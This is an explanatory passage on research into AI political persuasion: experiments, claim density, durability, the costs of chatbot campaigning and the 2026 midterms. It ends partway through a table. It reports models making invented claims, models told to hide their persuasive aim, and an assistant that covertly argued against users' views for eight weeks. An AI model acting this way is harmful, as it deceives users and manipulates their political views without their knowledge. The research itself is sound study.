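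Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence. Most of Claude's lead over the canvassers seems to have come from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher.

These people could donate at most £1, from money the researchers had just given them, so the result doesn't show that Claude would do three times as well at signing up monthly donors. The canvassers might also do better on a doorstep than in a chat window. But the result is strong evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as their questionnaire answers.

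### Why more claims might persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI is more persuasive than people because it writes so much, so quickly, that it can fit far more claims into a conversation. The AI writes roughly 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater writes fewer than 300, based on multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns.

There are several pieces of evidence for this account:

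- Slowing the AI down cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead vanished at the same time.
- Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only about half as much.
- Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. It was a better predictor than the number of words.
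- Once the researchers adjusted for claim density, there was no clear difference left between humans and AI.

The election experiments also support this explanation, since bots without facts were much less persuasive. But claim density probably isn't the only factor. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. Each claim seems to persuade more when a human makes it, perhaps because humans choose claims better or because they come across as more human, which participants also said of the slowed AI compared with the fast one. The handicap also changed length, speed and claim density at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

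It is also unclear why a larger number of claims would persuade people, and the data can't be used to distinguish between three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little. Or most claims might do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. For example, a shopkeeper who has heard nine arguments about air quality might change her mind after a tenth about delivery hours. Or people might not weigh the claims at all and assume that a case with so many claims behind it must be strong. The first two explanations are fairly reassuring, because people would be responding to the content of the claims. The third is much less reassuring, because irrelevant or invented claims would work just as well.

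Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections. They expected opinions formed this way to fade faster than those formed by talking to a human, but this did not happen.

Others have proposed explanations that don't involve claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had persuaders try to steer people towards a right or wrong answer in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed, whichever answer it argued for. An analysis of the wording suggested that this was because Claude expressed more conviction. That doesn't seem to explain the later results with debaters and canvassers, where the AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for such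 language did not shrink its lead. Conviction could still explain the results for quizzes but not politics, because a person who doesn't know the capital of a country has little to go on except how sure the other person sounds.

Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that she suspects people see machines as less fallible than humans. Some evidence counts against this as an explanation for AI's persuasiveness. Waldron describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert had written them. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, nobody told the participants which partners were AI, although some must have guessed when 294 words arrived instantly.

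### False claims and why people miss them

In the 2025 British experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When researchers instructed GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from about 80% to about 60%, Science News reports. Rand's explanation is that a model has only so many good facts on a given topic, so if it has to keep producing more, it eventually uses weak ones or makes them up.

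Most claims in the election experiments were accurate, but in all three countries the bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The researchers checked the claims with an AI model, which they validated against professional fact-checkers. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people also judged the claims, and their ratings showed the same pattern. Rand thinks the models are copying their training data, since other studies have found right-leaning content on the internet to be less accurate on average. The bots made false claims despite instructions to stick to facts, so such instructions are not enough to prevent them.

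AISI says its findings do not imply that false claims persuade better than true ones. In the comparison with skilled humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A model that could find 37 true and relevant facts might therefore be just as persuasive as one that invents a third of them. In that comparison, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

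More worryingly, participants didn't notice the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the share of false claims they had heard was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The study doesn't establish why, but the pace must be part of it. With 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, a new one arrives about every 23 seconds, and looking up even a quarter of them would probably take longer than the conversation. A language model also writes invented statistics as fluently as real ones, so people can't spot them by their style. To notice an error without looking it up, people need to know something about the topic, and most people know little about most policy questions. In line with this, AI's lead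 over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. That difference is small, which suggests that ordinary background knowledge gives only modest protection.

### How much of the effect lasts

Rand told the news agency AFP that about half of the effect in the 2025 British experiments remained after a month, slightly more than the 36% to 42% measured for GPT-4o. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. He noted that effects lasting a month are fairly rare in social science.

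The longest follow-up so far is much less impressive. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their comparison of AI with skilled humans. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, most of them about ten months later.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
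| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The AI conversations still had a statistically significant effect of 1.9 points (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The remaining effect of the human conversations was 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

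These figures partly answer an old objection to survey experiments, that participants may tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, participants would have little reason to still be doing that ten months later. But the follow-up shows only that about 2 of the 13 points were real changes of opinion. The other 11 could have been real changes that faded, or some of them could have been politeness.

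Fading matters less to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election, because the effect needs to survive for only a few days. An organisation that wants to change what a country thinks about immigration would have to keep the conversations going, and nobody has yet tested whether repeating them makes the effect last or build up. The quiz experiment gives a small reason to doubt that it would, because Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same people, while the human persuaders did not.

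### Why earlier studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, or about half a point on a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points.

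Part of the explanation is that in 7 of the meta-analysis's 12 comparisons, participants read a single fixed message instead of having a conversation. Five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, with messages of fewer than 200 words. A word limit removes the advantage AI seems to have in longer conversations, much as the handicap did in the contest with debaters. One study also asked people how persuasive a message seemed instead of measuring whether it changed their minds.

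The results of the seven studies also varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tested the type of AI model, the format and the topic one at a time, and none made a significant difference. When they put all three into one statistical model, AI was much less persuasive relative to humans in fixed messages than in conversations. That is consistent with the later experiments, but Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that a model with so many factors and only 12 data points can fit almost any data.

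The old finding still holds in part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues contributed two of the 12 comparisons, using conversations with Claude 3.7, so not every result close to parity came from an old model or a fixed message. The results probably mean that AI has no general advantage in persuasion, but has one when it is told to use facts and can write at length to someone who keeps reading.

### Who took part, and in what setting

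These results may not apply to everyone, because the participants in all three sets of experiments came from paid online survey platforms and agreed to have a conversation. In the comparison with skilled humans, AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined, so it doesn't depend on one unusual kind of person. But every subgroup consisted of people who sign up for studies, and there is much less field evidence on everyone else.

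All the conversations were in text. A chatbot that had to speak could not deliver 294 words at once, and because listening is slower than reading, it might lose some of its advantage. Human persuaders might also do better in person, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that make this less likely. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, attentive listening during video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither study involved people meeting face to face.

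The persuaders and participants were also strangers. People take advice from friends, doctors and colleagues partly because they know them, and a debating champion in a 14-minute chat lacks that trust. AI has out-persuaded skilled strangers, but no comparable experiment has tested it against people the participants already knew. The experiments also didn't use AI assistants or companions that participants had been talking to for months.

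## Whether persuasion is one general-purpose capability

The second premise in the case for concern is that a system able to persuade for one purpose can also persuade for others. The term "general-purpose" comes from economics, where Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) used it for a few inventions, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, that changed most of the economy. Economists usually give three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps getting better and cheaper to use, and it makes it easier to invent other things. Most technologies meet these criteria to some degree, so the question is to what extent automated persuasion does.

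### How much of the economy is persuasion

The best-known evidence that persuasion could be useful almost everywhere is an estimate by the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer in *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995). They weighted each relevant occupation in the American employment statistics for 1993 by how much of the work consists of changing minds. The 5.17 million teachers and professors, for example, got a weight of 0.75, so they count as 3.88 million full-time persuaders. Antioch's *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, published by the Australian Treasury, reproduces the whole calculation.

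| Weight | Main occupations | Full-time persuaders (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lawyers and judges, public relations specialists, actors, social and religious workers | 2.16 |
| 0.75 | Managers, sales staff, teachers, supervisors | 25.96 |
| 0.5 | Police, health workers, claims adjusters, authors | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | Natural scientists, legal assistants | 0.20 |

The total is about 31 million out of 119 million workers, or 26%. With the same weights, Antioch gets 29% for 2003 and 30% for 2009. Some of the increase may not be real, because the census reorganised its list of occupations between 1993 and 2003 and the new list included more jobs that involve persuasion.

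One objection to the estimate is that nobody spends a whole career persuading. Lawyers also draft wills and look up case law, and teachers mark homework. The weights are guesses rather than measurements of working time. Halving the weight for lawyers would lower the total by only about a third of a percentage point, because there are so few of them. The estimate depends mostly on the 0.75 given to managers, sales staff, teachers and supervisors. If that weight were 0.5, the total would be 19% of employment, and at 0.25 it would be 12%.

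Estimating persuasion's share of GDP from its share of employment requires another guess. McCloskey and Klamer noted that the sectors where people mostly talk for a living, such as trade, finance and government, made up 58% of American GDP in 1991, and thought it plausible that about a quarter of GDP was persuasion. Antioch calculates that if persuasion is 30% of work and workers receive 60% of national income, their persuasion accounts for 18% of GDP. Antioch then adds 8 to 10 percentage points by assuming that a fifth to a quarter of the income from capital also comes from persuasion, which has no more evidence behind it than the original weights.

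Even by the lowest of these figures, persuasion would be a very large activity, found in almost every sector. But the figures measure how much persuading people do, much of which chatbots can't do at present. Managers account for more than a third of the persuaders in the 1993 table, and they mostly persuade colleagues who know them, often in person. The experiments on AI persuasion, by contrast, tested text conversations between strangers.

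McCloskey expected persuasion to remain work for people as machines took over other tasks. In her 2016 book *Bourgeois Equality*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), she writes that work will increasingly consist of making decisions and persuading others to agree, and less of manual work. She thought economists feared technological unemployment because they left persuasion out of the national product. If AI can do a good part of the persuading, her argument is less reassuring about jobs than it seemed in 2016.

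### Improvement and further inventions

Automated persuasion has clearly improved. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which AI was no more persuasive than human communicators on average, and a debating system from 2021 that could not match professional debaters. By 2026, frontier models were beating world champions, at least in text. This improvement may not continue, because making models larger helps only a little and the easy gains from post-training could run out.

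The evidence is weakest that automated persuasion leads to further inventions. Electric motors let manufacturers redesign their factories, because each machine could have its own motor and no longer had to stand near a central steam engine. Automated persuasion has so far led to few changes of this kind. Researchers have built software that predicts which reply will persuade someone most, and a tool for coaching debaters, but both just produce more persuasion.

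It therefore seems more accurate to call language models the general-purpose technology and persuasion one of their uses. This doesn't undermine the second premise, which requires only that the ability to persuade carries across purposes. But it does mean that persuasion can improve as a by-product of work on language models for coding or customer service, even if nobody invests in persuasion itself.

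### One model for any client

Calling persuasion a "general" capability can mean that any client can use the same model, or that skill at one kind of persuasion predicts skill at another. A locksmith is general in the first sense if he will open anyone's door, and in the second if he is also good at opening safes.

There is good evidence that one model can persuade on behalf of many clients. The 2025 British experiments showed that a new instruction is enough to change a model's topic or side. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite studies in which AI talked people into and out of conspiracy beliefs, changed their moral views and got them to buy things. Human persuaders can switch sides too, as debaters do in tournaments, but a campaign that wants 10,000 of them has to find and train 10,000 people.

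### Changing opinions and getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) provides the main evidence on whether skill at one kind of persuasion predicts skill at another. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which frontier models tried to get people to sign real petitions from groups such as the Woodland Trust, Liberty and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Participants counted as having signed only if, after a conversation of about seven minutes, they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

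In the first experiment, in September 2025, the share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. Participants also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition after a persuasive conversation. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the share who signed was 19.7 points higher. The researchers changed the instructions and some of the petitions between the experiments, so the larger effect doesn't show that the models improved.

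The first experiment combined five models with three types of instruction, making 15 versions of the persuader. The versions that did most to increase support for a petition did not tend to gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across these versions, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. Both are lower than we would expect if persuasion were a single skill.

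These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on only 15 and 8 data points. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about -0.5 to 0.5 for the first and -0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist. The eight strategies also gained similar numbers of signatures, and noise can easily hide a correlation when the real differences are small.

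The results for particular instructions are more convincing. The table compares telling a model to provide facts about the issue with other instructions. Effects on support are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Experiment | Outcome | Facts about the issue | Other instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Support for the petition | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| First | Signing (percentage points) | +12 | +13 |
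| Second | Signing (percentage points) | +16 | +20 |

Facts were the best way to change people's opinions of the petition, as in earlier studies, but they had no such advantage in getting people to sign it. In the second experiment, they were the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Describing all the strategies to the model and letting it choose was the most effective approach, at 23.7 points. The amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (about 0.86 in both experiments) but not with whether they signed.

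A likely reason is that the two effects happen in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already likes the idea of protecting ancient trees needs a reason to spend two minutes signing now, rather than another fact about oaks. Political scientists call prompting supporters to act mobilisation, and have long treated it as separate from persuasion.

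Persuasion is probably not a single skill at a fine-grained level, because the best instructions for one goal may be mediocre for another. It may well be one in a broader sense, since the same frontier models are good at both tasks, and AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising money for charity. But signing a petition takes little effort, and none of these results show that the ability extends to getting people vaccinated or selling them a house.

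The divergence is a minor inconvenience for someone using AI to persuade people, who can change strategy by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to measure the danger. Nearly all the research described so far measured opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that its conclusions about which methods work best may be wrong for behaviour. A developer that tested only whether a model changes opinions could approve one that is unusually good at getting people to act.

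### Why finding the right facts is hard

There is also a theoretical reason to think that persuaders in different fields face the same problem. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) uses computational complexity theory, the study of how much calculation a problem requires, to explain why persuasion has always taken so much skilled labour.

In his model, a persuader knows some true facts and chooses which to report. The listener updates her beliefs using only the facts she hears. The persuader wants to report a set of facts R that raises her belief in some claim E to at least a chosen level p (that is, P(E | R) ≥ p).

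Suppose a campaigner wants to convince a shopkeeper that closing the city centre to cars would be good for her shop. The campaigner knows three relevant facts:

- **Customers:** most of her customers drive.
- **Car park:** a free car park will open next to her shop, at the edge of the closed area.
- **Roadworks:** roadworks will block her street for the first year.

Suppose she starts with 100 equally likely scenarios, and the closure helps her shop in 40 of them. Each fact rules out some scenarios, and her new belief is the share of the remaining scenarios in which the closure helps. The numbers in the table are invented, but they are consistent with the rules of probability.

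| Facts she hears | Her belief that closure would help |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Customers | 25% |
| Car park | 40% |
| Roadworks | 30% |
| Customers and car park | 80% |
| Customers and roadworks | 10% |
| Car park and roadworks | 30% |
| All three | 50% |

No single fact helps the campaigner, so someone who judged the facts one at a time would report none of them. But the first two together raise her belief to 80%, because they leave 10 scenarios open and the closure helps in 8 of those. Since each fact can change the meaning of the others, the only method certain to work in every case may be to try every combination. Three facts have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion.

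Being persuaded is much easier, because once the campaigner has mentioned the customers and the car park, the shopkeeper has to evaluate only one combination. Computer science has many problems like this, where a proposed solution is easy to check but apparently hard to find. Wojtowicz argues that persuasion belongs to a class of them called NP-complete. No known method solves every problem in this class quickly, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. He thinks this helps explain why people accept arguments they could in principle have worked out from public information.

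The published proof has a gap, although the result holds. The proof starts from exact cover, the puzzle of picking sets from a collection so that every element is in exactly one of them, and represents each set as a fact. But the argument only ensures that no element is in all the chosen sets, whereas an exact cover requires that no element is in more than one. For example, no element is in all three of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, but each element is in two of them. A similar argument works for set cover, another NP-complete puzzle, where the question is whether a limited number of sets can include every element. Each element represents a doubt in the listener's mind, and each set represents a fact that removes some doubts but also rules out one scenario in which the claim is true. With suitable probabilities, the listener is convinced only if a small enough number of facts removes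 every doubt, as in set cover.

#### What this means for more computing power

If a persuader had to try every combination of facts, more computing power would help little. Each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time. That would be a reason to doubt that faster computers will lead to irresistible arguments.

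But the result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. When facts don't interact, a persuader can report the ones that help and leave out the rest, as in Wojtowicz's example of cherry-picked data. A persuader also doesn't need the best combination, only a better one than a human would find. Language models probably find good combinations the way people do, by recalling arguments that have worked before, but they know far more arguments. The theorem puts no useful limit on how persuasive that could make them.

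The model also relies on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It assumes the persuader knows how the listener will react to each fact, though a real chatbot can only guess this from what she types. It further assumes the listener never wonders what the campaigner has left out. Antioch describes work by the economist Paul Milgrom in which sophisticated buyers assume the worst and buy less when a seller omits important information. A shopkeeper who thought like this would ask about roadworks. The model also leaves out lying, and a chatbot could skip the search by inventing a convenient fact.

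Here too, "easy to check" means only that the shopkeeper can easily see what the reported facts imply. She can't easily tell whether they are true or whether a missing fact would change her conclusion. In the example, a campaigner who says only true things leaves her 80% confident, when all the facts together support 50%.

The theory gives some support to the idea of a general skill, since a barrister, an advertiser and a campaigner all have to select the right facts for a particular audience. But it covers only persuasion by information. The petition experiments suggest that getting people to act depends less on information, so the theory probably explains changes of opinion better than donations or signatures.

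### Why the ability is hard to remove

Wojtowicz doubts that persuasion can be separated from the rest of what a model learns. If it could, a developer could try to remove it. Wojtowicz compares persuasion to drug discovery, where scientists showed that a program built to avoid toxic molecules could be reversed to look for more toxic ones. Similarly, a system that explains things well will generally be able to manipulate people well.

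Persuading people with facts seems to take the same skills as teaching. A good tutor works out what a pupil already believes, picks the facts that will change it, puts them in a sensible order and answers objections. A salesperson does the same with a different aim. McCloskey and Klamer gave teachers and sales staff the same weight, 0.75, when they estimated how much work is persuasion. The instruction that makes a model best at changing political opinions is to provide plenty of facts, which would also suit a tutor. A model loses its lead over skilled humans when it has to write short messages at a slow pace, but those limits would also make it a worse tutor or adviser.

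Some other techniques look easier to separate from a model's other abilities. A model can teach chemistry without asking people to imagine how much they will regret not signing a petition. A developer might have good reasons to train it to avoid such appeals, but the petition experiments suggest that this would have a limited effect on how persuasive it is. The model that could use every strategy raised signing by 23.7 points, and the one told to stick to facts about the issue still raised it by 16.2.

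A better reply to the inseparability argument is that developers don't need to remove a model's persuasive skill. They can train it to decline some uses while it stays just as able to explain and advise, much as a barrister who refuses certain clients is no worse in court. The model might refuse to campaign for a candidate, for example, but still explain that candidate's tax plan.

Such refusals are hard to design because explaining and persuading overlap. If a model refuses to argue for closing the city centre, a campaign could instead ask it to explain the benefits of the closure, an ordinary request, and never ask about the drawbacks. Refusals also leave the skill available to whoever decides what the model refuses. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could influence a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to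 the models.

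## From a persuasive conversation to influence on a population

The third premise, that automated persuasion can reach many people cheaply, depends on how many people will talk to a chatbot without being paid.

### Four numbers to multiply

Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it leads to a simple formula:

*population influence = people reached × share who engage × persuasive effect × retention*

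Here the people reached are those who get the invitation, such as a text message or an advertisement. The share who engage is the fraction of them who then have a conversation. The persuasive effect is measured in percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the result is a number of people.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 residents about closing the city centre to cars, and 2% of them, or 2,000 people, talk to its chatbot. If the conversations raise support among those people by 10 percentage points, the campaign gains 200 supporters. If 40% of that gain lasts a month, it still has 80 of them.

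Because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. A chatbot that persuades 10 people in a hundred would do very well to persuade 20, whereas the share of people who engage could in principle rise fiftyfold, from 2% to everyone. Low engagement therefore limits influence the most in this example, and a change in engagement could have the largest effect.

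The formula leaves out several things. People who reply to a campaign's text may be easier or harder to persuade than those who ignore it. Some who reply will repeat the arguments to friends, which would add to the total. The other side may also have a chatbot, and the two effects could partly cancel.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of each step. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total, then bought real advertisements to find out what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot.

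In the first experiment, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supports the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, but the two groups showed no detectable difference.

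The second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage, and both the chatbot and the advertisements took the conservative side on the minimum wage. They won over almost exactly the same share of people, though the advertisements did better by 0.06 points on a five-point scale of agreement.

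So the chatbot was no more persuasive than an advertisement once people were paying attention. But an advertisement can interrupt a video someone is already watching, while a person has to start typing to use a chatbot. The table shows Chen and colleagues' estimates for each way of getting attention.

| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | Assumed effect after five weeks (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
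| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports the policy five weeks later, which is a lower bar than changing someone's vote.

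The price in the first row comes from campaign workers, who said that 1,000 showings cost about $50 in the 2024 election. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life, because they had told participants to watch carefully. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 showings.

For the second row, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations. When they offered people a dollar to talk, they got 102 conversations for $96.35 in advertisements and $168 in gift cards. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, or roughly 2% of the total at most. Even if AI became free, these conversations would cost nearly as much, because almost all the money is spent on recruiting people to have them.

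#### The discount on advertisements

The chatbot looks cheaper in this table mainly because of the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would carry over to real YouTube viewers. The median answer was 14%, the lowest was 1% and the highest was 60%. They applied the lowest answer to advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

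With the median answer instead, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. They become the cheapest option if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. Google's data also suggest a much lower price per 1,000 showings, between $2.70 and $8.10, which would further reduce the cost per persuaded voter.

There are decent reasons to be pessimistic about advertisements, since field experiments often find that campaign contact has almost no effect, and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. Some of that pessimism should apply to chatbots too. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than the paid participants on Prolific. They present their cost calculation as rough, with wide bounds, and it doesn't establish that AI is the cheaper method.

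#### How far the chatbot could scale

Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Meta has a far larger audience, but few people respond. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (just under 1%) typed at least two messages.

If 130 million American adults responded at the same rate, the chatbot would hold about 1.1 million conversations and gain about 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach about 42 million people and gain 21,000. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, then, the chatbot gains one supporter for every 2,300 people who see its advertisement, and YouTube gains one for every 2,000. This difference is small, yet they conclude that ordinary campaign methods are much easier to scale.

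The chatbot figure is probably too high, since it depends on 130 million people behaving like the first 8,253. The advertisements also came from a university, and people respond to universities more readily than to most other organisations. A party that asked strangers to chat with its bot might get fewer replies.

### Why other studies rate AI well above advertisements

The election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues seem to contradict this, since even their American chatbots had about four times the effect of political advertisements. Part of the disagreement is that the studies compared AI with different things. The election study used the average advertisement, as AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* explains. Chen and colleagues used specific policy advertisements and a teacher's video that they chose because it had worked unusually well in earlier research.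 A chatbot could beat the average advertisement about a presidential candidate but only match a good one about college fees.

The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments also wrote less, typically fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, compared with roughly 1,900 for the models that later beat debaters and canvassers. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbots to emphasise rapport and empathy instead of the large number of facts that worked best in later studies, so the chatbots were probably much less persuasive than even the models of the time could have been.

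Those models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations behind the systems that companies sell in late 2026, so the finding that AI merely equals an advertisement may no longer hold. The cost estimates are more robust. If a better chatbot doubled the lasting effect to 10 percentage points, the price per persuaded voter would fall to between $24 and $37, but the choice between a 1% and a 14% discount on advertisements changes the comparison far more. A better chatbot also wouldn't increase the number of people who respond to the advertisement, and it might lose some of them if it needed a longer conversation.

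### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

One way around the attention problem is to build persuasion into an assistant that people already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Joshua Kalla also worked with Chen on the cost study, so the two results that cast the most doubt on AI persuasion come partly from the same researcher.

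Kalla randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

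| Treatment | Effect (standard deviations) | Effect on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If the groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way. The effect of hidden persuasion could then be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.12, and the effect of the open conversation would be between about 0.27 and 0.45. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow both ranges, and dropouts would widen them. Either way, the gap between the two treatments is much too large to be chance, but the hidden effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

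The most likely reason that eight weeks did less than one conversation is that most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The average covers everyone in the group, presumably including people who never raised the subject. If one person in ten had raised it, an average effect of 1 percentage point would mean 10 points among those who did. Another possible reason is that a chatbot can't argue as hard when it has to hide its purpose. Under the first explanation, influence would grow with the number of relevant conversations, but under the second, more conversations might not increase it much.

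Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is the best evidence so far that the experimental results don't carry over to ordinary use. But it covered one policy over eight weeks, and people might talk to an assistant about an election, a war or a local scandal much more often than about an economic policy. The chatbot also waited for the topic to arise. A chatbot that kept raising the topic would have more chances to persuade, although users would be more likely to notice.

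### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how much campaigns use AI, which experiments can't show. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that let language models text voters. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to talk to people, and the software can then hold thousands of conversations in a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used such a system even though he is "personally pretty against AI" and wants to restrict new data centres.

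One firm that sells this service, Vector Political, sent about 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, a response rate of 1.2%. That is close to the rate Chen and colleagues got on Meta. A campaign can therefore start tens of thousands of conversations without paying the participants, which was far from certain two years earlier. We can't tell from these figures whether anybody changed their mind, because the firm didn't leave a control group of similar voters uncontacted. Some of the conversations were also meant to collect opinions, and others may have ended after a reply or two.

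Advertising involved far more money. Campaigns spent an estimated $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* puts the 2024 total at about $50,000 and reports close to 300 AI-generated ads in 2026. The estimates come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising.

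The $187 million paid for promoting the AI advertisements, and campaigns might otherwise have spent much of it on ordinary ones. It shouldn't be counted as spending on automated persuasion, because a person usually decides what an AI advertisement should show, and the advertisement can't answer a viewer's questions. Some of the advertisements may not have been aimed at undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that they mostly entertain people who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers without winning votes.

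The election results don't settle the matter either. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, and the Democrats won by a landslide. The Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race in Michigan after one advertisement showed him hiding in a Trojan horse, and James Talarico won in Texas after another showed him defacing a Bible. But nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the advertisements, and a party heading for defeat may have more reason to try something new. The headline of Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* is firmer than the evidence in the article, which consists mainly of strategists' opinions and includes no measurement of the advertisements' effect. The strategists may well be right, since many of the advertisements were too absurd for anyone to believe.

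### What 35,000 conversations might achieve

The formula gives a rough idea of how large an effect Vector Political's conversations could have had. It does not estimate the actual effect, because the inputs come from different studies of different people.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | | 3,000,000 |
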